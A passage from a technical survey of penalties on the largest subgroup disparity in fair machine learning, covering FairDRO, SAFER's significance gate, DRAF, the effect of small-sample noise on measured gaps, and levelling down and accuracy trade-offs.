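| Direct penalty on the largest gap | 4.86 | 8.55 | 17.58 | 9.79 |
| Penalty on the variance | 4.62 | 9.74 | 12.33 | Failed |
| FairDRO without gradual updates | 5.76 | 5.50 | Not reported | Not reported |
| FairDRO | 1.99 | 5.20 | 14.25 | 7.07 |

Gradual updates appear to help a great deal on the income data, but accuracy fell from 81.55% to 79.23%. Jung and colleagues report the smallest gap that each method achieved while keeping at least 95% of the accuracy of ordinary training, so the two versions may only have struck different trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. On the reoffending data, the improvement of 0.30 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.92 between runs.

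The direct penalty reduced the gap on every task, but by less than FairDRO did. Jung and colleagues attribute this to noisy estimates from small batches and to the use of a smooth loss in place of error rates. FairDRO differs in both respects, since it bases its weights on actual error rates across all the training data, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. The variance penalty failed on the toxic comments because its gradients exploded. Each batch in that task contained 24 comments, or two to three for each combination of label and ethnic group.

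FairDRO's success depends partly on negative weights, which a softmax never produces. Removing them raised the gap on the income data from 1.99 to 5.76, but slightly reduced it on the age data, to 13.75.

### When smoothing leaves too little slope

A separate temperature controls the soft counts inside each disparity. Jin, Li and Feng (2024) varied it in a study of two groups, *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers*. They compared the share of each group scoring below a threshold and penalised the largest difference at any threshold. They smoothed only the counts and used a hard maximum.

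Jin and colleagues tried widths of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 (converted from their inverse scale). Widths of 0.1 and 0.05 gave the best trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. They attribute the poor results at 0.02 to vanishing gradients, the drawback of narrow soft counts described earlier.

The hard maximum worked well in this study. On census income data, the penalty reduced the largest difference between men and women from 36.6 to 11.5 points, while a penalty on the difference in average scores reduced it to 22.4. With the hard maximum, average precision, a measure of prediction quality, fell from 76.8% to 73.9%. The hard maximum may have worked because differences at neighbouring thresholds are closely related, so a change in the worst threshold alters the correction much less than a change in the worst subgroup would.

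*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also found that sharp smoothing can stall training. SAFER uses a smooth switch to ignore gaps below its noise threshold. The switch halves a gap's slope at the threshold and reduces it to less than 1% of its original value when the gap is five points below the threshold. To prevent stalling, SAFER adds a small penalty that the switch does not affect. Without this addition, the disparity on the COMPAS reoffending data stayed near 0.06 for every penalty weight of 5 or more. With it, the disparity fell to about 0.018 at a penalty weight of 100.

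### Computing the weights on all the data

Full-data estimates are the most direct remedy for batch bias. If the softmax weights come from gaps measured on the whole training set, as SAFER measures them, no subgroup is absent and the errors are much smaller than in a batch.

The slopes can still come from batches. Once the weights are fixed, and the direction of each gap is known, the penalty on acceptance rates gives each person a fixed coefficient:

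sum over subgroups of q × direction × (1/n_g if the person is a member, otherwise 0, minus 1/n)

Here n_g is the size of the subgroup, n is the size of the dataset, and the direction is +1 if the subgroup's rate is too high and −1 if it is too low. Multiplying each person's soft decision by this coefficient and adding the results gives a sum whose gradient any random batch, once scaled up, can estimate without bias. Members of a rare subgroup then have the right influence on average, though it still comes as occasional large contributions to the gradient.

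Each update of the weights requires an extra pass through the data. This pass computes only predictions, not gradients, so it takes less computation than a training pass. The weights also become outdated between updates. Jung and colleagues updated them once per pass through the data on most tasks, but every 100 steps for the toxic comments, where training lasted only three passes. Full-data estimates do not remove errors caused by the limited size of the training set.

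### Averaging over time

Combining the measurements from many batches takes less computation, but the result depends on whether the program averages the weights or the gaps. In the two-subgroup example above, the second subgroup's weight was either 0.50 or almost zero, so averaging the weights gives 0.25, no matter how many batches are included. Averaging the measured gaps first gives the true value of 0.10, and a softmax then gives the correct weight of 0.007. Averaging the weights is reasonable for FairDRO because it computes them from all the data.

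Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, propose gradual updates for worst-group loss. They argue against jumping straight to the exact softmax weights, because high losses early in training may only mean that the network has not learned much yet. Applied to disparities and starting from equal weights, the core of their update is

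new weight ∝ (old weight)^(1 − a) × exp(a × gap / T)

where a is between 0 and 1. This is the same as taking a softmax over a running average of the gaps in which each new measurement counts for a share a. They report better results than earlier methods on tasks such as learning from unbalanced data, but they did not test disparities.

If a is 0.1 and the errors in different batches are independent, the running average reduces the typical error by about 77%, from 0.03 to 0.007. The drawback is that the average responds late to changes in the gaps. With subgroups A and B at T = 0.005 and a step size of 0.02, averaging eventually stops the swings, but at first it still ranks A as the worst-treated subgroup long after B has overtaken it. Starting from x = 0, training overshoots to x = 0.15, where B's gap is 25 points, larger than either gap was at the start. The swings then take dozens of steps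 to die down. Averaging therefore works best when the network changes slowly, as it does late in training when the step size is small.

### Lowering the temperature gradually

Training can start at a high temperature T, which spreads the penalty over many subgroups while the gaps are still changing quickly. Lowering T later concentrates the penalty on the worst-treated subgroups. The step size has to fall in proportion, so going from T = 0.05 to T = 0.005 requires steps a tenth as large. This is easy to arrange because many training schedules already reduce the step size over time.

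This reasoning is the main support for gradual cooling. FairDRO's schedule slows changes in the weights, but it has no temperature to lower. Cooling also cannot fix noisy gaps, so T should stop falling once it reaches the typical error in those gaps.

### Averaging the worst few subgroups

A designer can avoid exponentials by penalising the average of the k largest gaps. The subgroups with those gaps each get a weight of 1/k, and the others get none. This cannot overflow, and errors that only reorder the worst k subgroups do not change the weights. With k = 2, the error that raised the second of the four gaps from 0.18 to 0.21 would leave the top two weights at one half each.

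But an error that moves a subgroup into or out of the worst k still changes its weight abruptly, by 1/k. More seriously, the average can hide a difference between the subgroups in it. For A and B, whose gaps are 0.20 − x and 0.10 + x, the average is 0.15 for every x, so a penalty with k = 2 does not bring the gaps closer together. Near-duplicate subgroups can also fill all k places and exclude a different subgroup with a slightly smaller gap.

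Gladin and colleagues' substitute for log-sum-exp offers a smooth version of this idea. If it averages over the subgroups instead of summing, no subgroup's weight can exceed 1/ρ times an equal share. With 1,000 subgroups and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 1%, so the correction must cover more than 100 subgroups. As the temperature falls, the penalty approaches the average gap of the worst tenth. The limit keeps a single faulty measurement from dominating training, but a subgroup treated far worse than all the others also gets at most 1% of the weight.

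## Small subgroups and disparities that are only noise

Measuring gaps on the whole training set removes the noise of small batches, but the training set is still a sample, so a small subgroup can show a large gap there by chance. A penalty on the worst disparity is especially sensitive to these chance gaps because it depends on the most extreme of many estimates.

### How large a gap chance can produce

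Suppose a classifier's true acceptance rate is 25% in each of 228 subgroups, so there is no disparity at all, and the training data contain 20 members of each. An acceptance rate estimated from 20 people has a standard error, or typical error, of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 20) ≈ 0.097

A gap three times this large would be rare in any single subgroup, but it could appear in any of the 228. The largest gap is about 0.29 on average. The most extreme subgroup usually has 10 to 12 acceptances out of 20, compared with the 5 expected at the true rate.

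This calculation assumes that the subgroups don't overlap, that chance affects each person's decision independently, and that the overall rate contains no error. The first assumption fails when subgroups are conjunctions of attributes. In the Adult training data of *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, the roughly 228 subgroups are conjunctions of up to four attributes, and each person belongs to about 15 of them. Errors in overlapping subgroups tend to go in the same direction, which makes the largest error smaller than it would be if the subgroups didn't overlap.

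The subgroups also differ in size. The average of 20 people per subgroup given earlier for this dataset is the 4,522 people divided by 228 subgroups, which ignores that a person can belong to several. Counting people once for every subgroup they belong to gives an average of nearly 300. But that average includes groups as large as "all men", while the smallest subgroups have as few as two members and produce the largest errors.

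The table shows the average size of the largest chance gap, in percentage points, under the original assumptions.

| Members of each subgroup | 4 subgroups | 228 subgroups | 10,000 subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 29 | 41 |
| 100 | 6 | 13 | 18 |
| 500 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The largest gap that arises by chance depends more on the size of the subgroups than on their number. Increasing the number of subgroups from 4 to 10,000 roughly triples this gap, while shrinking each subgroup from 2,000 members to 20 multiplies it by about ten.

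Noise can also hide a real disparity. Suppose one of the 228 subgroups has a true acceptance rate of 40% and the others still have 25%. If each subgroup has 20 members, the 40% subgroup has the largest measured gap, without a tie, in only about one sample in twelve. In most samples, a penalty on the largest gap would start by correcting a subgroup that the classifier treats like the rest.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in every summary of group disparities they examined, including the largest gap and the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest. When all groups have equal true rates, an error in either direction makes the rates look unequal, so the errors cannot cancel out. For the variance of the groups' rates, the size of the bias is known:

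average measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

Subtracting the last term removes the bias. Lum and colleagues give no such formula for the largest gap. They warn against measuring uncertainty by simple bootstrapping, which recomputes the disparity on random resamples of the data. Resampling adds more noise, so the estimates need a second correction. On the Adult data, disparities that were statistically significant without correction were no longer significant after both corrections.

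### Two guarantees and what they require

As described earlier, the size weight reduces this problem. Kearns and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every subgroup's size-weighted disparity in a sample of m people differs from its true value by at most about

√(((VC(H) + VC(G)) × log m + log(1/δ)) / m)

This holds for every classifier in a family H at once, so it covers whichever one training selects. The formula leaves out a constant and some smaller logarithmic factors. VC is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of rules is. It is the largest number of people the rules can divide into members and non-members in every possible way. For linear rules over d attributes, it is d + 1.

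The guarantee requires a large sample of people drawn independently from the population where the classifier will be used. On Communities and Crime, the classifiers used 122 features and the subgroups were defined by 18 attributes, so the two VC dimensions add up to 123 + 19 = 142. Even with a constant of 1 and no logarithms, the bound for 1,994 communities is √(142/1,994) ≈ 0.27. Size-weighted disparities cannot exceed 0.25, so the bound is uninformative for this dataset. By the same rough formula, a bound of 0.01 requires about 1.4 million records. Auditing a finished classifier on fresh data to the same precision requires about 190,000, because only the subgroups' VC dimension counts.

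A small subgroup's own gap can remain unknown even when its weighted score is accurate, because dividing the score by the subgroup's small share magnifies any error. Kearns and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that some allowance for small groups is statistically unavoidable.

Kim and colleagues prove a bound for gaps without a size weight. They compare a group's scores with everyone else's, using whichever function from a fixed family best separates the two. With probability at least 1 − 1/n, the largest true gap exceeds the largest measured one by at most

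4R + 2B × √(2 × log(2nM) / n_min)

where n is the number of people, M is the number of groups on the list and B is the largest value the functions can take. The key quantity is n_min, the size of the smallest group on the list (or of the smallest set of non-members, if that is smaller). R measures how easily the classifier and these functions can fit random labels in a sample of n_min people. For linear models and suitably restricted neural networks, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n_min.

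For 100,000 people, 650 groups, a smallest group of 1,000 and B = 1, the second term is 0.39. Multiplying the number of groups by a thousand raises it to only 0.45, but halving the smallest group raises it to 0.55. A designer can therefore protect many groups without loosening the bound much, provided none of them is small. Like the first bound, this one is too loose to certify most real classifiers.

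### DRAF: leaving out the smallest cells

Kim and colleagues built their training method, DRAF (doubly regressing adversarial learning for fairness), around this result. The list of groups contains every cell above a minimum size, the marginal groups, and the groups defined by two attributes. The remaining difficulty is that finding the best separating function for each of several hundred groups at every training step would be slow.

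DRAF uses a single discriminator instead. This is a small second model, g, that receives only the classifier's score for a person. For each group on the list, the person has a membership value of 1 (member) or −1 (non-member). An adversary gives each group a weight, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, and adds up the weighted membership values to get one number per person, the mixture. DRAF then computes

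2 × covariance of the mixture and g(score) / variance of the mixture

If all the weight is on one group, this value equals that group's gap, which is the average of g among its members minus the average among everyone else. The adversary can always put all the weight on the worst group, so the maximum value is at least that group's gap. Training alternates between updating the adversary's weights and discriminator to raise this value and updating the classifier to lower its prediction loss plus λ times a rescaled version of this value.

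The bound can be loose in theory. If the list contains both women and men, equal weights on the two cancel out, and the variance in the denominator can become tiny. In runs on online comments, however, the weights settled close to a single group, and for a single group the formula gives the exact gap. The adversary learns by gradient steps, so it can also miss the worst group, as any heuristic auditor can. The main advantage is speed, as going from 16 cells to 16,384 increased the running time by only 27%.

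Kim and colleagues tested DRAF on four datasets, with acceptance rates as the main measure:

| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Occupied cells | Cells with at most 1% of the data | Minimum cell size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 48,842 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 1% |
| Dutch census (occupation) | 60,420 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 30% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 3,365 | 3 | 24 | 3 | 0.1% |
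| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | 1,180 | 1,175 | 1% |

In Communities and Crime, the average occupied cell contains fewer than two communities, and only five cells hold more than 1% of the data. DRAF therefore protected most of the communities only as members of broader groups.

DRAF was compared with GerryFair and with a penalty on the marginal groups alone. On the Adult and Dutch data, the three methods performed about equally well. On the comments, DRAF was slightly better than GerryFair when the marginal disparities had to be small. On Communities and Crime, DRAF beat the marginal penalty on both marginal and subgroup fairness. It beat GerryFair on marginal fairness but not on subgroup fairness, which GerryFair is designed to improve.

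Kim and colleagues wrote their own version of GerryFair for this comparison because the public software handles only error rates and they needed acceptance rates. Instead of playing the game described earlier, their version trains by gradient descent and applies a softmax to the cells' size-weighted disparities. The comparison is therefore one of the few tests of a softmax over disparities, but it is not a demanding one. Almost every cell on Communities and Crime has a weighted disparity below 0.01, so at a temperature of 1 the softmax would weight the cells nearly equally. A lower temperature might have made this version of GerryFair a stronger competitor.

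Kim and colleagues also checked whether including smaller cells helps the people in them. They varied the minimum size and compared each cell's disparity on new data with its disparity under an ordinary classifier. Disparity always fell in the largest cells. In medium-sized cells, it fell only if the minimum was low enough to include them. In the smallest cells, it stayed about the same or rose at every minimum size, and the change varied widely. Adding tiny cells to the list therefore did not reliably protect their members, as the bound suggests.

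### Testing whether a gap is real

A large gap takes fewer people to establish than a small one, but a minimum subgroup size is the same for both. The result of a statistical test depends on both the subgroup's size and the gap. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* uses one of two such tests, depending on how many people there are in each of four categories: accepted members, rejected members, accepted non-members and rejected non-members.

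If every category has at least 30 people, the first test computes the gap between members and non-members and its standard error. It reports a disparity if the gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When the true gap is zero, this happens about 5% of the time.

If any category is smaller, the second test starts by treating every possible set of population shares for the four categories as equally likely, then updates these probabilities using the observed counts. It draws many sets of shares from the updated distribution and computes the gap for each. If the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero, the test reports a disparity.

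Some subgroups are too small for either test to detect any disadvantage. If a classifier rejects 90% of all applicants, the test can detect a disadvantage only in a subgroup with at least 35 members, and at that size all 35 must be rejected. A fair classifier with that rejection rate would reject all 35 about 2.5% of the time. If the classifier rejects half of all applicants, a subgroup of ten is large enough, but only if at least nine of its members are rejected.

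Testing many subgroups raises the same problem as picking the largest estimate. If 228 subgroups have no true disparity, a test at the 5% level will still flag about 11 of them by chance. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* does this when it counts disparities, using a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the subgroups it reports, but not in its training method or its main measure of fairness.

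### How SAFER decides which gaps to penalise

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes SAFER, a training method that builds a test of this kind into the loss. SAFER estimates each subgroup's rate from soft counts. It then compares how probable the decisions are if members and non-members share a single rate with how probable they are if each has its own. The likelihood-ratio statistic Λ is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first. The penalty applies mainly when √Λ is above 1.96.

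Suppose the acceptance rate is 25% among a very large number of non-members and 45% in a subgroup. With 20 members in the subgroup, √Λ is 1.94, just too low to be statistically significant. With 200 members, it is 6.1.

SAFER turns this into a threshold for the gap itself:

threshold = 1.96 × |gap| / √Λ

The penalty applies only to the part of the gap above the threshold. For the subgroup of 200, the threshold is 6 percentage points, so 14 of the gap's 20 points count towards the penalty. A gate, the smooth switch described earlier, applies the threshold.

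SAFER recomputes the threshold before each training step and freezes it during the step, so that training cannot lower the penalty just by raising the threshold. Suppose the gap equals a parameter x, the threshold equals 2x, and x is 1. Without freezing, a step that reduces the gap minus the threshold raises x to, say, 1.1. The gap grows from 1 to 1.1, but the penalty falls because the threshold grows from 2 to 2.2. With the threshold frozen at 2, a step that reduces the same difference lowers x and so narrows the gap.

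When every gap is well below its threshold, the gated penalty has almost no slope, so it barely affects training. A small ungated term, 0.003 times the average of √Λ, still penalises every gap and prevents the stalling described earlier.

SAFER avoids the more familiar ratio of gap to standard error because that ratio can become extremely large in tiny subgroups. If the network gives every member a score near 1, the estimated standard error is almost zero. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* tried penalising this ratio on the Adult data. In runs that were nearly as accurate as ordinary training, about 3% of the subgroups, all very small, accounted for 99% of the penalty.

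Noise also affects the likelihood ratio. In the opening example, a subgroup with 11 acceptances out of 20 has a √Λ of about 2.9, so the worst gap would open the gate even though it arose purely by chance. Even a subgroup of two people, both accepted, reaches 2.4, although this happens by chance one time in sixteen. The cut-off of 1.96 is reliable only in larger samples, and it does not adjust for the number of subgroups. The gate therefore removes most chance gaps but lets through some of the most extreme ones. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* leaves a correction for the number of subgroups to future work.

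### SAFER's results

The main measure of fairness in the experiments is the "significant excess", the distance from zero to the nearer end of a gap's 95% confidence interval. If a gap of 0.20 has an interval from 0.05 to 0.35, its excess is 0.05. If the interval includes zero, the excess is zero. The experiments average this excess over all subgroups, using gaps in true positive rates on new people.

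The table compares SAFER to a mean squared penalty and to the better of two penalties from the fairret toolkit. Each figure is the lowest log loss among the settings whose average excess was at most half that of an ordinary network.

| Dataset | Average excess, ordinary network | SAFER | Squared penalty | Better fairret penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.020 | 0.383 | 0.411 | 0.427 |
| COMPAS | 0.129 | 0.625 | 0.634 | 0.637 |
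| German Credit | 0.001 | 0.535 | 0.536 | 0.541 |
| Taiwan Credit | 0.006 | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.462 |
| US health coverage | 0.090 | 0.520 | 0.522 | 0.524 |

SAFER also beat both fairret penalties on every dataset, but significant excess is a measure that favours it. The measure counts gaps that might be due to chance as zero, and SAFER gives those gaps little weight. A method that narrowed them as well would not score any better for doing so.

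The team isolated the gate's effect by removing it and keeping everything else the same. The clearest result came from German Credit, which has 500 people for training and about 32 subgroups. In an ordinary network trained on this data, a test could confirm a disparity in an average of only 0.3 subgroups per run. With the gate, the log loss stayed near 0.53 up to a penalty weight of 20, whereas without it the log loss was 0.60 at a weight of 5 and 0.69 at 20.

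A network gets a log loss of 0.69 by giving everyone a probability of 50%. In this dataset 70% of people have good credit, and predicting 70% for everyone would give 0.61. The ungated penalty therefore made the network's predictions worse than this constant one, by penalising gaps that were probably noise. Comparing the gated and ungated penalties at the same weight is somewhat unfair, because removing the threshold makes the penalty stronger. A designer could lower the weight, and at a weight of 1 the ungated network still had a log loss of 0.53. But the designer would need to know that the gaps were noise, which is what the gate is meant to detect.

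The gate made little difference where real disparities existed. Removing it had no visible effect on COMPAS and did harm on Adult only at penalty weights above 1.

The team then built an artificial dataset with 34 small groups, 24 of which had a true positive rate 15 percentage points too low. At a log loss of about 0.46, the average excess in the largest disadvantaged groups was 2.3 points with SAFER, 4.7 points without the gate and 4.3 points with the squared penalty. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* calls this evidence directional because the differences were not statistically significant.

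The same experiment shows a penalty fitting noise. Twelve of the disadvantaged groups each had only about six positive training examples. The squared penalty narrowed their average gap by 9.0 points on the training data but by only 3.7 points on new data. SAFER narrowed it by 9.8 points on the training data and 7.1 points on new data. The networks trained with either method predicted much less accurately than an ordinary network, which had a log loss of 0.36, so some of the narrowing may reflect cruder predictions.

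### When a real harm is too small to confirm

The test can miss a real gap when a subgroup is small. In the artificial data, it confirmed the same 15-point disadvantage in only 9% of groups with about 5 positive examples, 52% of those with 30 and 95% of those with 120. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that SAFER withholds the correction when a real disparity goes unconfirmed. The ungated term then provides only weak pressure to reduce the disparity. Lum and colleagues make a similar objection to leaving small groups out of an analysis, because doing so can further marginalise people who are already marginalised.

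The objection is serious, but the gate treats small subgroups better than the full size weight does, because it depends more on the number of people in a subgroup than on their share of the population. In the earlier example with 100,000 applicants, the size weight ranked a 2-point gap in a subgroup with 40% of applicants above a 30-point gap in a subgroup with 2%. The smaller subgroup has 2,000 members, which is ample evidence that its gap is not just noise. With gaps measured against non-members, SAFER would penalise about 28 points of the smaller subgroup's gap and about 3 points of the larger subgroup's. Collecting more data in the same proportions would lower SAFER's thresholds but leave the size weights unchanged.

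For subgroups that remain too small, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating the question as unresolved rather than concluding that the classifier is fair. It advises developers to publish the raw gaps, their confidence intervals, the subgroup sizes and the smallest gap that the data could have revealed, without which an average excess of zero means little.

A designer can also require less evidence by lowering the confidence level from 95% to 80%. The gate would then open at 1.28 standard errors and protect smaller groups. But if none of 228 subgroups had a true disparity, it would open for about 46 of them instead of 11. The lower level could be reasonable where missing a harm is much worse than losing some accuracy.

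**Collecting more data** is the most direct remedy, but it is expensive. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people. Confirming a 15-point gap in true positive rates took about 120 people with positive labels, so a subgroup where a quarter of people have them would need about 480 members. The problem that Himmelreich and colleagues found with size weights also arises here. A developer who collects more data on a mistreated group makes the model look less fair, so the decision to collect it should not rest with the developer alone.

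**Pooling.** A small subgroup's estimate can borrow information from other people. *MESD* (2026), which compares how stable a model's explanations are across subgroups, uses a standard formula for this:

pooled estimate = a × subgroup's own average + (1 − a) × overall average, where a = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of people in the subgroup and k sets the strength of the pooling. (*MESD* pools separately for people with positive and negative labels.) With k = 20, the formula would halve a 30-point gap in acceptance rates for a subgroup of 20 people but reduce it by only 0.3 points for a subgroup of 2,000. It shrinks real gaps as well as noise, so pooling with the whole population makes a mistreated minority look better treated than it is. Pooling with related subgroups makes more sense when they are likely to face similar treatment. For example, the estimate for black women over 60 could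 draw on black women of other ages, though this would hide part of any harm that affects only the older women.

When developers suspect harm in a subgroup too small to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends direct inquiry into how the decision procedure works, which features it uses, how a protected attribute could affect the outcome, and what the organisation's records show about its practice. In the General Motors case, for example, the company's hiring history and seniority rule together explain why the layoffs hit black women so hard, and this explanation doesn't depend on how many of them there were.

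## What the penalty costs, and who chooses the subgroups

Even when a disparity is real and well measured, training can close it in a way that helps nobody. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 10% of one group and 30% of another, and the second group's error rate can't be reduced with the available data. Training can still eliminate the disparity by raising the first group's error rate to 30%. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that it is common among fairness methods.

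### When levelling down pays

Whether training levels down depends on the penalty weight λ and the size of the better-off group. In the example, the extra mistakes raise the overall error by 20 points times the better-off group's share of the population. If the penalty is the raw gap between the two groups, the penalty term falls by 20 points times λ. Levelling down therefore lowers the total loss whenever λ is greater than that share. If the better-off group is half the population, λ must exceed 0.5, but if it is 5%, λ need only exceed 0.05. A rich subgroup class contains many small subgroups, so training with an unweighted penalty can worsen predictions for a small group that happens to do well while adding little to the overall error.

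The full size weight gives some protection against levelling down, which then improves the training objective only if λ exceeds 1/(1 − share). This threshold is 2 for a group that is half the population and about 1.05 for one that is 5%.

In practice, classifiers usually mix levelling down with real improvement. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a screening model that misses more cancers in black patients than in white patients. A developer can flag more of the black patients whose risk is uncertain, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by flagging fewer white patients, but this detects no additional cancers. The second step happens because changing the least certain predictions equalises rates with the smallest loss of accuracy, and every group has some of those predictions.

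In standard examples from both Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, two popular toolkits, the gap between men and women closed partly because the worse-off group's rate rose and partly because the better-off group's rate fell. Fairness reports tend to give only the difference between the two rates, which hides the fall.

Lowering one group's rate sometimes serves a purpose. A college with 1,000 places has to admit fewer men to admit more women. Accurate cancer detection has no such fixed supply. Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept that levelling down can work as a temporary protest. For example, one Oregon county stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while a court considered whether same-sex couples could marry.

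### What worst-group loss avoids, and what it gives up

Group DRO minimises the highest average loss of any group, so levelling down does not improve its objective. In the example, making the first group's predictions worse leaves the worst error rate at 30%.

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof that minimising the worst-group error never leaves any group with a higher error rate than equalising error rates would. If a classifier has the same error rate e in every group, its worst-group error is e, so the lowest achievable worst-group error is at most e. A classifier that achieves this minimum therefore has an error rate of at most e in every group.

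On the COMPAS reoffending data, with groups defined by race and by sex, the minimax classifier had an error of about 32.5% in the worst-off group and as low as 29.5% in other groups. A classifier trained for equal errors had an error of about 38% to 39% in every group, so equalising errors left even the worst-off group with a higher error. These errors were measured on the training data, and neither method could find its exact optimum.

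The worst-group target has its own costs:

- **It can demand large sacrifices for small gains.** If the 30% error could fall to 29%, but only by raising the other group's from 10% to 28%, the worst-group target would accept the trade.
- **It tolerates gaps.** Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, note that accuracies can differ by at most 1 minus the worst group's accuracy. If the worst group's accuracy is 70%, that permits a gap of 30 points.
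- **It says little about the other groups.** With three or more groups, *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) points out, many solutions can share the same worst error and treat everyone else very differently. The remedy in its title is to minimise the worst error, then the second worst, and so on.
- **It is useless for false positive rates alone.** A classifier that rejects everybody has a worst false positive rate of zero.
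- **Bad data in a small group can control it.** According to *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (2023), someone able to corrupt a small fraction of the data can ruin the error rate of a group of about that size.

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, address part of the third problem by looking, among the classifiers with the lowest worst-group risk, for one where no group could do better without another doing worse. *M²FGB* (2025), a subgroup method for decision-tree models, uses the same idea under the name "no unnecessary harm". *OxonFair* (2024) notes that ordinary training can already give the lowest possible worst-group loss, in which case none of this changes anything.

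### Levelling down across intersections

Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect levelling down when there are many subgroups, because the best-off and worst-off subgroups may contain only a small share of the people. Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) therefore looked at those two groups directly in *Fair Without Leveling Down*. They trained networks to recognise smiles in celebrity photographs, treating sex, youth, attractiveness and pale skin as protected attributes. The last column gives ε, the differential fairness score, which is based on the ratio between groups. A lower ε is supposed to mean a fairer model.

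| Method | Lowest false positive rate of any group | Highest | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8% | 36% | 0.36 |
| Adversary that guesses protected attributes | 7% | 32% | 0.31 |
| Removing protected information from the features (INLP) | 9% | 34% | 0.32 |
| Blending examples from different groups (Fair MixUp) | 8% | 37% | 0.38 |
| Reweighting groups (FairGrad) | 14% | 39% | 0.34 |

FairGrad did worse than ordinary training for both the best-off and the worst-off group, yet its ε was slightly better. (The improvement in ε is smaller than the variation between runs, but the score certainly failed to register the harm.)

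Maheshwari and colleagues count a method as levelling down if either group does worse than under ordinary training. This test is loose enough to include INLP, which lowered the best-off group's score by one point and raised the worst-off group's by two, a trade that many people would welcome.

More worryingly, their methods helped less when there were more protected attributes. The best method improved the worst-off group's result on these photographs by 26 points with one protected attribute, but by only 3 points with four. With four, only the adversarial method beat ordinary training. They attribute this to having fewer examples per group. None of their methods penalised the largest disparity, so it is unknown how much adding attributes would weaken that penalty.

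Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured levelling down on four prediction tasks from US Census data. The method tested gives each group its own threshold to equalise both true and false positive rates across groups, a standard called equalised odds. It narrowed the gap across cells of race and sex by 8.7 points, but accuracy fell by 13.3 points for the population and by the same amount for the worst-off cell, which the correction should have helped. Part of this loss arises because the method targets balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive and negative labels). On that measure, the population lost 5.7 points and the worst-off cell 3.2.

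### Definitions that guard against it

Maheshwari and colleagues propose a score that combines the worst group's result with a comparison between groups. Written in terms of error rates, it is

α × (highest error) + (1 − α) × (lowest error / highest error)

where the designer picks α between 0 and 1, and a lower score counts as fairer. With α = ½, error rates of 10% and 30% score 0.32, and levelling down to 30% each raises the score to 0.65. So the formula does punish levelling down.

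The score also penalises some real improvements. If the second group's error falls from 30% to 20% and the first group's stays at 10%, the score worsens from 0.32 to 0.35. This happens because the second term equals 1 when the groups are equal and shrinks as the gap widens. Maheshwari and colleagues' published results fit this formula, so it is not just a misprint. They warn that whoever chooses α can abuse the choice.

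A simpler safeguard is to set a floor. Mittelstadt and colleagues would require a minimum true positive rate, acceptance rate or other relevant measure for every group, instead of requiring equality. In a training loss, this would mean penalising the largest shortfall below the floor. Making a better-off group worse off could then never reduce the penalty. They concede that reaching a given level of equality this way usually reduces accuracy more, because raising one group all the way to the other's level means overturning predictions the classifier made with fairly high confidence.

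Diana and colleagues show that such a limit can increase overall error. On COMPAS, the most accurate classifier had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. Capping every group's false positive rate at 5% raised the overall error to 39%, and a cap of zero raised it to 44%.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests keeping the equality requirement but adding a separate baseline for each group, so that a classifier cannot achieve equality by levelling down. In the opening example, the classifier would have to reach 10% for both groups. If no classifier can do that on the available data, someone has to decide which requirement to relax.

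### When equal rates cost accuracy

A classifier that accepts two groups at the same rate must make some errors if the groups' outcome rates differ. Suppose 70% of one group and 50% of another would repay a loan. These shares are the groups' base rates. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, under equal acceptance rates, the error rates for the two groups must add up to at least the difference in base rates, which is 20 percentage points here.

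The proof has two steps. First, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its acceptance rate and its base rate. A lender who accepts 60% of a group in which 70% would repay must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. Second, if two groups have base rates of 70% and 50% but the same acceptance rate, the distances from that rate to the two base rates add up to at least 20 points, so the groups' error rates do too. If the designer tolerates a 5-point gap in acceptance rates, the minimum total falls to 15 points.

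When one group is small, the penalty can have little effect on overall accuracy even if it causes many errors within that group. If the smaller group is 5% of applicants, a lender could accept 70% of everyone with an overall error of 1%. All the errors would fall on the smaller group, a fifth of whom would receive loans they could not repay.

Equal error rates avoid this particular conflict, since a perfect predictor satisfies them. They do, however, conflict with equal acceptance rates. A group's acceptance rate is

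true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

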